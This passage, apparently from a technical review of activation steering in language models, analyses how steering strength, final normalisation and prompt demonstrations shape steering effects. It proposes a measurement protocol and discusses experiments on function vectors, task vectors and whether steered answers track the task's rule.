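The probabilities vary less simply with α. Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z after the contexts of the target concept minus its average after the other contexts. Steering multiplies the probability of each token by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The probability of z rises with α while M(z) exceeds the average M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average also rises with α, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high M. Once the average passes M(z), the probability of z falls. The probability of most tokens therefore rises and then falls, and only the tokens with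 the highest M keep gaining probability.

The position of the peak depends on the context. Suppose steering adds 4 to the logit of "icy", 2 to "cold" and 0 to "warm" on each of two prompts.

| Prompt | Before ("icy", "cold", "warm") | "Cold" after steering | Change in margin of "cold" over "warm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 9%, 90% | 31.5% | +2 |
| B | 10%, 50%, 40% | 38.7% | +2 |

The same shift makes "cold" more likely on prompt A and less likely on prompt B, where "icy" overtakes it. The log-odds of "cold" against all other words also move in opposite directions, rising by 1.54 on A and falling by 0.46 on B. Only the margin of "cold" over a single named word reveals that the shift was uniform, because it changes by the same amount on both prompts.

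The total probability of the target concept rises steadily along a roughly S-shaped curve. The curve's exact shape also depends on the context, because the tokens within a concept have different values of M and different starting probabilities. Theory and experiment also agree that, near α = 0, the model's prediction loss on ordinary text grows with α². At these strengths the logits shift in proportion to α, so halving the strength halves the effect but cuts the damage to about a quarter. This is a good reason to measure δ at low strengths.

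Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer GPT with nine million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with vectors for twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. They found the bump-shaped curves across models, but they plotted only tokens that were among the most probable at very high strength, a selective sample of the vocabulary. The tokens that came to dominate were those with the most extreme M when they steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered a middle layer. This would be expected if the layers after the edit make its effect on the logits differ from a fixed αWv.

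For whole concepts, another language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept. The S-shape appeared in most cases, and the judge caused some of the exceptions. With Gemma 3 1B, the judge counted words like "cold" and "sad" as expressions of evil, which caused an early spike that a more precise instruction largely removed. None of these tests shows that the logit shift is the same across prompts. Each next-token curve varies the strength on a single prompt, and every prompt can produce a bump even if the underlying shifts differ.

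### Final normalisation

Real transformers normalise the residual stream before the unembedding. A common form, RMSNorm, rescales it to a fixed length and multiplies each coordinate by a trained factor. Let h be the final residual stream, d its width, and u the difference between the two answers' unembedding rows, with the trained factors included. The margin is then

m = √d (u·h) / ‖h‖.

If a vector αv reaches this point unchanged, the new margin is √d u·(h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖. For a small addition at right angles to h, the effect is about α√d (u·v) / ‖h‖. The same addition therefore moves the margin half as far when ‖h‖ is twice as large. If demonstrations increase the norm of the final residual stream, a constant shift there will produce a positive interaction even without redundancy between task representations.

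Even a vector unrelated to either answer can do this. Suppose v is orthogonal to both h and u, and αv has the same length as h. Adding αv makes the residual stream √2 times as long, so normalisation shrinks every margin to 71% of its original size. A margin of −2 on an open prompt rises to −1.41, and a margin of 4 on a specified prompt falls to 2.83. The effects are +0.59 and −1.17, and the interaction is 1.76.

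One can test whether a change in length causes the interaction by recomputing the steered margin with ‖h‖, the length from the unsteered run. If the interaction disappears, the change in length was responsible. If it remains, multiplying each δ by ‖h‖ also removes the effect of different starting lengths. The model performs neither calculation, so these results can supplement the ordinary δ but not replace it.

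### When steering overwhelms the prompt

At very high strengths, normalisation removes the influence of the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits of a transformer as the unembedding of the normalised sum h + αv + R(α), where h is the residual stream at the edited layer and R(α) is everything that later layers add. Those layers normalise their inputs, so R(α) stays bounded as α grows, and αv becomes much larger than the other two terms. When the experimenter steers every position, the logits therefore approach the unembedding of the normalised v, which is the same for every prompt.

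This has an awkward consequence for the redundancy test. If the steered margin approaches the same value K on all prompts, δ(x) approaches K − m(x), and the interaction approaches

mean m(specified) − mean m(open).

When the output no longer depends on the prompt, the interaction approaches the difference between the baseline margins. With baseline margins of 4 and −2, that difference is 6, so the test would give a strong positive result for any vector, including a random one.

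Experiments show signs of this regime. Bigelow and colleagues found that beyond a certain steering strength, the share of answers fitting the persona moved towards 50%, even after very many examples. A fixed preference for "Yes" or "No" would have the same result, since each answer fits the persona on half of the questions. Xu and colleagues report that preference log-odds grow roughly linearly at small strengths, then bend and level off. They attribute the levelling off to activations leaving the region that the model can process reliably, though final normalisation would also contribute.

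### A measurement protocol

No published procedure combines all the necessary controls, but the following steps cover the problems described so far.

1. Separate the data. Use one set of items to build the vector, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third to measure δ. Tan and colleagues divide each dataset 40–10–50 in this way. For antonyms, keep both words of a test pair out of the other two sets, or the vector may contain the answer.

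2. Sweep the strength in both directions. Tan and colleagues use seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarise the effect as the slope of a straight line through the margins. Fit that line only where the curve is straight, and look at individual inputs as well as the average. Record the utility log-odds at each strength, and discard strengths at which the output degenerates or no longer depends on the prompt.

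3. Give each query in an open and a specified form, and compute I from the same pair of answers. Add a version with equally many demonstrations whose outputs are shuffled, as in the experiments of Todd and colleagues. If δ shrinks just as much there, the length of the prompt may explain the change better than the task does.

4. Compare inputs with similar baseline margins. A query usually has a higher margin after demonstrations, so an exact match may require fewer demonstrations or harder queries in the specified form. Where matches are scarce, plot δ against m(x) for both kinds of prompt and compare the curves where they overlap. An interaction that vanishes at equal margins gives no evidence of redundancy beyond what the starting margin explains.

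5. Measure δ on content-free inputs, again with a fixed pair of words. This estimates the part of the effect that needs no query. Use several placeholders, because "N/A" is itself an unusual input and the model may react to it in its own way.

6. Repeat everything with random vectors and with vectors for other tasks, all scaled to the same length as the vector under test. Random vectors show how much any disturbance of that size changes the margins, and vectors for other tasks show what a more natural direction does. Scaling matters because vectors from different prompts can differ greatly in length. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors became much longer once the prompts used to build them contained an example. After scaling to equal length, those vectors had less effect than vectors built without examples. Equal length does not make a strength reasonable, however, since all the vectors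 may be far larger than the changes that prompts normally cause.

7. Report an interval for I based on paired differences. For each query, subtract δ on the specified prompt from δ on the open prompt, then resample whole queries to see how much the average varies. Suppose that δ has a standard deviation of 2 on each kind of prompt and a correlation of 0.72 between them. With 100 queries, pairing narrows the 95% interval from about ±0.55 to ±0.29.

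The interval matters most when the result is close to zero. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) uses a paired signed-rank test to check whether steering shifts a model's interpretations from their baseline. The same test could compare δ on open and specified prompts, but a non-significant result would not show that the effects are equal, because the sample may be too small to detect a difference. To support a claim of no interaction, the whole interval should lie within a range that the experimenter declared negligible in advance.

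There is no agreed value for that range. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts a steering effect as meaningful if it changes the logit difference by at least 0.2, but says that the size needed for a real change in behaviour is not well established. A shift of 0.2 raises a probability from 50% to 55%. With the standard deviations above, an interval of ±0.2 would take a little over 200 queries. Fitting the interval inside a range of ±0.2 would take more, unless the estimate were exactly zero.

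## Does the effect vanish when the prompt already specifies the task?

Once a prompt contains demonstrations of a task, a vector that supplies the same information should have little left to contribute. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, state the assumption behind this argument: adding a task vector to the hidden state of a bare query should approximate the effect of putting the demonstrations in front of it. They start from a Bayesian view of in-context learning, in which the model infers a task v from the demonstrations Z and answers the query x accordingly:

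P(y | x, Z) = ∫ P(y | x, v) P(v | Z) dv.

When the demonstrations make one task nearly certain, P(v | Z) is concentrated on that task, and specifying it again changes almost nothing. When they leave the task in doubt, a vector that specifies it should still help, just as more demonstrations would. The prediction therefore applies to prompts from which the model has already identified the task, and a prompt that is clear to a human reader may not be one of them.

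Kwon and colleagues compared the label probabilities a model gives after 30 demonstrations with those it gives when a vector is added to the bare query. They measured the gap with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Across four classification tasks and two models, a smaller gap correlated with higher accuracy, and most correlations exceeded 0.6 in magnitude. Because they rescale the label probabilities to sum to one, a vector that raises them all by the same factor does not narrow the gap. But a vector that raises the probability of one label on every input could narrow it if the demonstrations also make that label more likely. The comparison does not test redundancy, because it adds no vector to the prompts with demonstrations.

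### Three vectors on prompts with eight demonstrations

Yang and colleagues applied three kinds of vector to the last token at layer 16 of Llama3.1-8B, both on bare queries and on prompts with eight demonstrations, which already specify the task. Without a vector, the model scores slightly below 80% on the prompts with demonstrations. All figures are averages over the seven tasks.

| Vector | Edit | Bare query | Eight demonstrations |
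|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state task vector | Overwrites the state | 37.80% | 56.12% |
| Function vector | Adds to the state | 37.30% | 74.78% |
| Learned task vector | Adds to the state | 83.49% | 84.61% |

Yang and colleagues' learned vector adds about five points to prompts that already demonstrate the task, but they trained it separately from the one they used on bare queries. They trained it on prompts whose demonstrations came from examples set aside for that purpose, which favours a vector that corrects the errors remaining after eight demonstrations. The gain shows that a fixed vector can correct some of these errors. It seems to contradict the redundancy argument, but it does not test whether the vector trained on bare queries becomes redundant when the prompt includes demonstrations.

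Some of those errors probably arise because the demonstrations specify the task incompletely. Yang and colleagues chose the demonstrations at random for each query, and TREC has six labels. If all six were equally common, eight random demonstrations would include every label only about 11% of the time. On the other prompts, a vector that promotes all six labels would supply the missing ones and so specify the task more fully, but a constant shift would be enough to do this. The extra gain alone therefore doesn't favour either account.

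As a baseline, one could fit a constant offset for each label on the same training prompts, add the offsets to the unsteered scores, and measure how much of the gain they reproduce on the four classification tasks. If they reproduced all of it, a constant bias would be enough to explain the gain. A clear shortfall would suggest that the effect depends on the input.

The table also shows that adding demonstrations to the prompt raises a learned vector's score by only about one point over its score on bare queries. The demonstrations seem largely redundant once the vector is applied, although both scores may simply be close to the best the model can do with a single vector.

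The two extracted vectors lower accuracy by about 24 and 5 points, whereas a redundant edit would leave the answers unchanged. The hidden-state vector probably lowers accuracy because it overwrites the model's state at the last token, as in the experiments of Hendel and colleagues. This discards what the model had worked out about the current query and inserts its state for a different query. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the inserted state specified the task perfectly.

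The function vector comes closer to having no effect, but a net loss of 5 points could mean that 12 points of right answers became wrong and 7 points of wrong answers became right. The vector is also weak at this layer, with only 37.30% accuracy on bare queries. Its failure to help when the prompt specifies the task is evidence of redundancy only if it works well when the prompt leaves the task open.

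### Adding to a state and setting it

Both drops depend on the kind of edit. Suppose a unit vector u represents the task. Its current strength in the residual stream h is s = h·u, and its usual strength when the prompt specifies the task is T. An "add" edit raises s by a fixed amount. A "set" edit replaces h with h + (T − s)u, which brings the strength to T whatever its starting value. For example, suppose T is 10 and the add edit raises s by 8.

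| Prompt | Strength before | After adding 8 | After setting to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task left open | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Task already specified | 10 | 18 | 10 |

Setting the strength and adding to it are identical edits on the open prompt. On the specified prompt, setting changes nothing, while adding raises the strength to 18, possibly more than any ordinary prompt produces. The answer may then stay the same, become more certain, or become less accurate if later layers cannot process such a large value, depending on how those layers respond to a stronger task state. Task encoding is therefore not refuted if adding still has an effect on the specified prompt.

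Setting has the opposite weakness, because the edit shrinks as s approaches T. Its effect should therefore fade on specified prompts whatever u represents. For example, if u only promotes an opening brace, but an instruction to write JSON also raises the strength of u, then setting u to its usual value will do little on instructed prompts. An experimenter who uses set edits should report the size of the edit on each prompt alongside its effect.

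Overwriting the whole residual stream is also a set edit, but it can have an effect even when the prompt already specifies the task. To have none, the inserted state must match the existing one in every respect, including its information about the query.

### Steering with and without the instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, used a set edit along one direction for formatting instructions, such as answering in lowercase or in JSON. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained the instruction, and averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. They used the direction of this average as u, and its mean strength on instructed prompts as T. They computed the vectors from about 450 synthetic examples per instruction. They then tested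 four instruction-tuned models (Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Mistral 7B) on 163 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark where a program can check whether the model followed each instruction.

Without the instruction, the models met the requirement about 10% of the time by accident, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction, they met it 60 to 90% of the time before steering, and steering produced a statistically significant improvement in two of the four models.

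For prompts like those that supplied T, the average set edit at the last prompt token is zero by definition. However, Stolfo and colleagues steer at every token position, including those of the answer, where the strength may be well below T. They do this because models tend to drift away from an instruction as they write. The improvement on instructed prompts may therefore come from restoring a task state that had weakened, which is consistent with task encoding.

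The two models without a significant gain are weak evidence that steering is redundant with the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues applied no steering for an instruction if no layer improved the score on validation data, so the lack of a significant gain may be partly because some instructions were not steered. High baselines also leave less room for improvement. A constant shift in log-odds that raises a score from 10% to 30% would raise 60% to 85%, but 90% only to 97%.

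For length limits, they derived a vector from general requests for brevity and added it at a fixed strength on 200 prompts that asked for at most n sentences. Compliance improved significantly for every n from 1 to 5. The vector is not equivalent to the written instruction, because it doesn't specify a number, but any push towards shorter answers helps a model stay within an upper limit. A request for exactly n sentences would be a better test, since general brevity would then also cause errors by making some answers too short.

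Stolfo and colleagues' experiments with forbidden words show more directly that a vector can fail to encode the instruction it was built from. They first built vectors from prompts that told the model to leave out a certain word. Adding these vectors made the word more likely, so they evidently encoded the word but not the prohibition. The team then built vectors from requests to include the word and subtracted them. This made the word appear less often, whether or not the prompt also forbade it. Lowering the word's score by the same amount on every prompt would have the same result, so a constant bias explains the persistent effect at least as well as an encoded task does.

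Even a clear instruction may fail to put the model into the task state. With formatting instructions in the prompt, the base version of Gemma 2 2B complied 36.2% of the time when steered with its own vectors, and 40.5% with vectors from the instruction-tuned version. A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so a vector can supply a task state that the written instruction failed to produce. The unsteered model's performance on the task would be a better measure of whether the prompt specifies it than the presence of an instruction.

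### From three demonstrations to ten

Demonstrations make it possible to vary how fully a prompt specifies a task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a separate function vector for each prompt with 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations, where earlier work had averaged over many prompts. To isolate the contribution of demonstration i, they blocked the last token's attention to everything except that demonstration and the query, which gave a vector v(i). The vector of the full prompt was close to a weighted sum of these:

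v ≈ Σ w(i) v(i).

The weights depend on a demonstration's position and are the same for all prompts in a batch. The average cosine similarity between the sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925. The sum recovered most of the actual vector's accuracy when injected into prompts without demonstrations.

This structure suggests why adding a function vector differs from adding demonstrations. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, each new demonstration takes attention away from other tokens. If every v(i) consists of the same task direction plus noise, more demonstrations reduce the noise in the vector without making it much longer. Adding a function vector to a prompt with demonstrations would roughly double the component along the task direction. This overshoot could explain the drop to 74.78% with the function vector in Yang and colleagues' experiment, although nobody seems to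 have tested this.

Wang and colleagues suggest, as a possible interpretation, that later demonstrations may be partly redundant with the vector formed by earlier ones, which would help explain why accuracy levels off in long prompts. They inject vectors only into prompts without demonstrations, so they do not measure how the steering effect changes as demonstrations accumulate. They also score each vector at its best layer and strength, so their accuracy figures would not show whether vectors from longer prompts are stronger.

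Their ambiguous prompts would suit such a measurement. About two thirds of the demonstrations in these prompts fit two tasks, such as changing a character and copying it unchanged, and the rest fit only the task the prompt requires. The model distinguishes the two kinds of demonstration. In prompts with ten demonstrations of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the selected heads' attention to demonstrations. That share fell to 32% when the researchers blocked information flow between demonstrations.

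An experimenter could keep the length and format of the prompt fixed and vary only the number of demonstrations that reveal the task. A vector that specifies the task should help most when no demonstration reveals it. A constant shift in the scores of certain words should raise their margins by the same amount however many demonstrations reveal the task. This would separate the effect of revealing the task from the effect of prompt length more cleanly than comparing zero demonstrations with ten.

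### Instructions and demonstrations as sources of the vector

The redundancy argument also assumes that the vector and the prompt specify the task in the same way. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) examines this by comparing function vectors built from short written instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city", with vectors built from demonstrations. For about 50 tasks, it identifies the 20 attention heads with the largest average effect for each type of prompt. The two sets shared only 7 heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models.

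Instruction-based vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. They were much less effective on prompts containing ten demonstrations with shuffled answers, where demonstration-based vectors worked. If the two kinds of prompt put the model into partly different states, a demonstration-based vector could improve a prompt that already contains an instruction without being merely a bias. A strict redundancy test should therefore use the same kind of prompt to derive the vector and to specify the task.

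Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once, which usually gave higher accuracy than either alone. Each vector may supply something the other lacks. But for some models and settings, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, and because a second copy contains no new information, the gain in those cases must have come from the greater strength. A prompt might likewise leave the task state below its most effective strength, so adding a vector could improve the answers even when the prompt already specifies the task.

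Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, built task vectors from either an instruction or four demonstrations per label, for four classification tasks and five models. To compare the two, they split the vectors into three parts. The "task recognition" part points along the sum of the labels' unembedding rows, so it should promote all labels together. The "task learning" part contrasts the correct label with the others, and the third part is the residual.

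On two tasks with two labels each, adding only the recognition part changed the preference for labels over other words but left the margin between the labels nearly unchanged, like the equal shift in the invented film-review example. Adding only the learning part changed the margin of the correct label. In a task with two labels, the learning part is a single fixed direction. If its effect were constant, the average margin of the correct label would not change on a balanced set. The change that Horiba and colleagues report must therefore come from either an unbalanced set or an effect that differs between inputs.

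They then varied the strengths of the recognition and learning parts, kept the residual, and searched for the most accurate combination. This search gave clearly larger gains than the same search along random directions for instruction-based vectors, but the advantage was smaller for demonstration-based vectors. High accuracy often required little of the learning part, perhaps because the model could already tell the labels apart and only needed to rank them above other words.

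Horiba and colleagues added all these vectors to queries without instructions or demonstrations, so the comparison does not show which kind becomes redundant when the prompt already specifies the task. Adding the recognition and learning parts separately to such prompts would show which one accounts for an effect that persists. Once the prompt has made the labels the most probable answers, the recognition part should no longer change the model's top answer, but the learning part still could.

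### Steering as a change in the prior over tasks

The Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues implies that the effect on log-odds should persist, because its steering term does not depend on the number of demonstrations. For a concept c and its complement c′, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The demonstrations in x affect only the last term. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds of the concept are a linear function of the hidden state, so adding a vector along the concept's direction shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt, as changing the prior odds would.

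Steering that shifts a model's belief in a task by the same amount on every input can still favor different words on different inputs. Suppose a model is undecided between giving antonyms and translating into Spanish, and each task almost determines the answer. If steering raises the log-odds of the antonym task by 2, the log-odds of "cold" over "caliente" rise by 2 after "hot →", and those of "short" over "alto" rise by 2 after "tall →".

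In this model, whether the effect fades depends on the alternative answer. Let π be the probability of the antonym task. After "hot →", the probability of "cold" is about π and that of "caliente" about 1 − π, while an unrelated word such as "the" has the same tiny probability under both tasks. Raising the log-odds of the antonym task by 2 then has these effects:

| Prompt | π before | π after | "Cold" over "caliente" | "Cold" over "the" |
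|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task left open | 0.12 | 0.50 | +2 | +1.43 |
| Antonyms demonstrated | 0.982 | 0.998 | +2 | +0.02 |

The effect fades in the final column because once the antonym task is nearly certain, making it more certain can hardly make "cold" more likely. Saturation does not explain the fading, since the last two columns are both log-odds margins. A bias that adds 2 to the logit of "cold" would raise both margins by 2 on both prompts. The redundancy test can therefore distinguish a change in the prior from a bias if the margin compares "cold" with an unrelated word, but not if it compares "cold" with the competing task's answer. Real models may not combine tasks so neatly, but both margins can be computed from the same logits.

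Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments could not have shown this fading, because the margin between "Yes" and "No" always compares the answers associated with two competing concepts.

Their equation distinguishes a change in the prior from additional evidence. The evidence term γN^κ grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations N, so each further demonstration adds less. If γ is 1 and κ is one half, five more demonstrations raise the log-odds by 1 when the prompt already has four, but by only about 0.25 when it has 100. A vector equivalent to a few demonstrations should likewise have less effect on the log-odds as N grows, whereas a change in the prior should have the same effect at any N. A constant steering term predicts the average behaviour well, which favours the prior, but only weakly, because the two possibilities differ most after many demonstrations, where saturation hides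 the difference.

The equation also covers prompts that conflict with the vector. Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B away from a persona while the demonstrations supported it. The persona's answer overtakes its rival when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

N* = (−(aα + b) / γ)^(1/κ)

demonstrations, where aα is the steering term and b the log-odds without steering or demonstrations. With b = −4 and the same γ and κ as before, the crossover comes at 16 demonstrations without steering. It comes at 4 if steering adds 2 to the log-odds, and at 36 if it subtracts 2. The model's answers shifted in these directions. Opposing demonstrations and steering thus offset each other gradually, and neither simply overrides the other.

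These conflicts are between one persona and its opposite, which is simpler than a conflict between antonyms and translation. Davidson and colleagues did use prompts with instructions for other tasks, but only to select attention heads. Bigelow and colleagues tested a closer case, a sentiment task in which they permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" so that the demonstrations contradicted the words' ordinary meanings. They report results similar to those for personas. A constant preference for certain labels cannot favour the permuted answer over the ordinary one in every class, as with the swapped film-review labels, so a vector that favoured it in every class would need an effect that depends on the sentence.

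## Does the steered answer change with the input as the task requires?

An effect that varies with the input can still be wrong for the task. Suppose an antonym vector raises the margin of "cold" over "short" by 3 after "hot →" and by 1 after "tall →". The second increase is in the wrong direction, because the antonym of "tall" is "short". Content tracking is stricter and requires the effect to change as the task's rule prescribes, so this margin should rise after "hot →" and fall after "tall →". To test for it, an experimenter has to know which answer the rule gives for each combination of edit and input.

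In antonym and translation tasks, the model's own associations with the query also vary roughly as the task requires. Shih and colleagues therefore taught a model an arbitrary rule for which they could work out the correct result of every edit.

### One edit of a hidden bit

The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, reads a sequence of moves and outputs the state after each one. In one version of the task, the eight possible states behave like the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k, and each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, j, −i or −j. The rules are i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = k, jk = i and ki = j. Swapping two different letters reverses the sign, so ji = −k. The order of the moves affects the state's sign but not its letter, so the model has to follow the whole sequence to determine the sign, which is the hidden bit. The prompts use arbitrary codes for the letters and signs.

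Suppose the trace has just reached −k. At the sign token, the experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at layer 12. This vector is the average activation for k minus the average for −k, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace that carries the sign. The text still shows −k. The model then processes the next move and predicts the sign of the next state.

| Next move | Next state from −k (original) | Next state from k (edited) |
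|---|---|---|
| i | j | −j |
| −i | −j | j |

If the model computes from the edited value, the same edit must change the answer from plus to minus when the move is i, and from minus to plus when the move is −i. A constant shift in the margin of plus over minus could produce either change, but not both.

The predicted sign agreed with the edited state on 80% of items in this version and on 91% in a second version, which follows the symmetries of a square. Agreement was only about 2% for control edits of the same rank, made in a random subspace or at right angles to the sign subspace.

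A constant preference could not produce these results. From any edited quaternion state, two of the four moves lead to plus and two to minus, so a model that always favoured one sign would agree half the time. In the second version, one of the moves is its own inverse, so three of the four moves lead to the same sign and a constant preference could reach 75%. (Both limits assume that the moves are equally common and that the unedited model makes no mistakes.)

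In the move-swap test, one of two further checks, Shih and colleagues compared how often the model's answer matched the actual move with how often it matched an alternative move that required the other sign. The gap was 0.57 for the quaternions and 0.68 for the square. Since there are only two possible signs, the model gave the right one about 79% and 84% of the time, respectively.

The other check tested whether the edit carries only the next answer. The researchers copied the activation from a real prompt in which the model was in the desired state but the next sign was the opposite of the one the new prompt required. In the quaternion version, the model followed the current move on about 80% of items and the copied prompt's continuation on 20%, a gap of 0.595. The gap for the square was 0.805. If the activation had carried only the next answer, the model would have followed the copied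 prompt's continuation more often than the current move.

The hidden variable is binary, which limits all three tests. Reversing the sign of the current state reverses the sign of the next state whatever the move, so the tests can't distinguish a model that applies the move to the edited state from one that inverts the answer it would otherwise have given. A hidden variable with three or more values would distinguish them.

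### Readable information and used information

The sign is printed in the text, and a linear probe can recover it perfectly from the edited token even in a model not trained on the task. But when the researchers edited the sign, that model stayed at chance, as did a model fine-tuned on the same sequences but only on the final answers. Only the model that learned to write every intermediate state used the edited value. The pattern held in Mistral-7B, where agreement was 93% and 94% with this training and between 44% and 54% without it. Decoding a task from an activation is therefore weak evidence that later layers use it.

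The edit works with just one dimension for the quaternions and two for the square, out of 3,584 in the residual stream. For the quaternions, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the sign token to the position where the model predicts the next sign, removed 94% of the effect. For the square, blocking four connections removed about 69%. These results make it more likely that later layers read the sign from the edited token, and less likely that the edit disturbs the model in some general way.

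In those experiments, the researchers supplied the correct trace up to the edit. When the model wrote its own trace and had made no mistake before the edit, one-step agreement was 90% for the square but 66% for the quaternions, below the 70% success criterion the researchers had set. Most final answers also followed the edited branch (85% and 72%). This persistence adds less evidence than it seems to, because once the model has written the altered next state, it can continue from its own text.

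The edit also differs from ordinary steering because it depends on the current state instead of being constant. Going from −k to k requires adding roughly the opposite of the vector that takes k to −k. The edit also changes the value that an operation acts on, while a task vector is supposed to specify the operation. The experiment gives a standard for content tracking, but it does not show that any steering vector meets it.

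### Function vectors held to the same standard

In the quaternion model, Shih and colleagues also built function vectors for reversing the sign, using attention-head outputs from the model's own traces. These vectors produced the target next state on 64.3% of new examples. They were 2.19 times as long as the corresponding edit to the sign subspace (the register edit), and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.254. Only 6 to 13% of the vectors' squared length lay in the sign subspace. The researchers conclude that edits with similar success rates are not necessarily similar edits.

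The two edits may still work partly in the same way. The function vector is 2.19 times as long as the register edit and has a cosine of 0.254 with it, so its component along the register edit is about 0.56 times that edit's length. This component might cause much of the function vector's effect, even though most of the vector points elsewhere. Removing the component from the function vector would test this.

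For ordinary language tasks there is no known state to edit, so the researchers asked whether a function vector recreates the activation the model produces when it performs the task naturally. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. Each of the 64 test prompts contained ten demonstrations with shuffled outputs. The score is the average gain in the right answer's margin over another word from the same set of outputs, scaled so that 1 equals the gain from replacing the last token's activations, at the chosen layer and all later ones, with those from a prompt with correct demonstrations.

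| Edit at the last token | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the natural size, they had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues conclude that successful steering at these sites does not restore the model's natural activation.

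The conclusion holds, but the ratios make the result seem more surprising than it is. The researchers took the vectors from attention heads in later layers than the ones they edited. Those heads have not yet written anything to the last token at the edited layer, so the natural activation there may contain little of the task. The weak effect at natural size is also close to what we would expect if the effect scaled in proportion to the vector's size. Dividing Qwen's 0.544 by 77 gives 0.007, which matches the observed value, and dividing Llama's 0.824 by 26 gives 0.032, which is about twice the observed value.

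These scores help test content tracking because they compare the right answer with another Spanish word. A vector that promoted every Spanish word equally would leave the margin between the two unchanged. If it favoured some words over others regardless of the query, the differences should roughly average out, since right answers and alternatives come from the same set. Llama's gain of 0.824 therefore suggests that the effect depends on the query. The gain is also specific to this vector, since the four other directions of the same length scored between −0.316 and 0.085.

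In Qwen, a gain on this margin is poor evidence that the vector encodes the past-tense rule, because a vector from another task, which could not carry that information, produced at least as large a gain. Two further directions, taken from the difference between correctly demonstrated and shuffled prompts, scored 0.612 and 0.613, but they come from the same task and could carry the same information as the vector. Any sufficiently large structured edit may weaken the influence of the misleading demonstrations, so that the model answers with the word it associates most closely with the query.

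The researchers tested one task and one layer per model, which they selected because steering worked there. The difference between Qwen and Llama could therefore come from the task, the layer or the steering strength. They edited only the last token, so the test would miss a task state at other positions or one formed in later layers.

In a further experiment with four tasks, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a separate task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. The model does not seem to convert the vector early, though later layers might still read the task directly from it. Subtraction can also overshoot, because if the intervening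 layers have already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it leaves a push in the opposite direction.

### Reassigning the labels

Another way to test content tracking is to keep the question the same and change which answer word is correct. Shih and colleagues let either of two arbitrary labels stand for the correct answer. Let g₀ be the change in the margin of label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. A vector whose effect follows the correct answer should make g₀ positive and g₁ negative. The part of the effect that follows the assignment is

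S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2,

and the part that stays with the label itself is

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2.

In Qwen, S averaged −0.315 and T −1.094, which gives g₀ = −1.41 and g₁ = −0.78. The vectors shifted Qwen towards label 1 under both assignments, and more strongly when label 1 was wrong. In Llama, S was −0.250 and T was 0.225. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, so difficulty with the new labels can't explain the result, at least in Qwen.

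As the researchers conclude, this rules out a vector that simply means "give the correct answer". It is weaker evidence against a vector that encodes a particular task, because an instruction to put a verb into the past tense, for example, specifies a word to produce and might not help a model choose the label that stands for that word.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, ran a closer test on vectors they had built from labelled choices. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The prompts offered the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. To steer from "taboo" towards "expected", the researchers took the average activation just before the answer in expected contexts and subtracted the average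 for taboo contexts. At that point the model is presumably preparing to write "C" in expected contexts and "A" in taboo ones, so the difference may contain a preference for a letter as well as a judgement about the behaviour.

They then froze the vector and changed which letters stood for the labels. The table shows the average effect over four models and three pairs of labels, minus the effect of random vectors of the same length. The middle column shows the effect on the margin between the two labels' original letters, and the last column shows the effect on the margin between their new letters.

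| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the current meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

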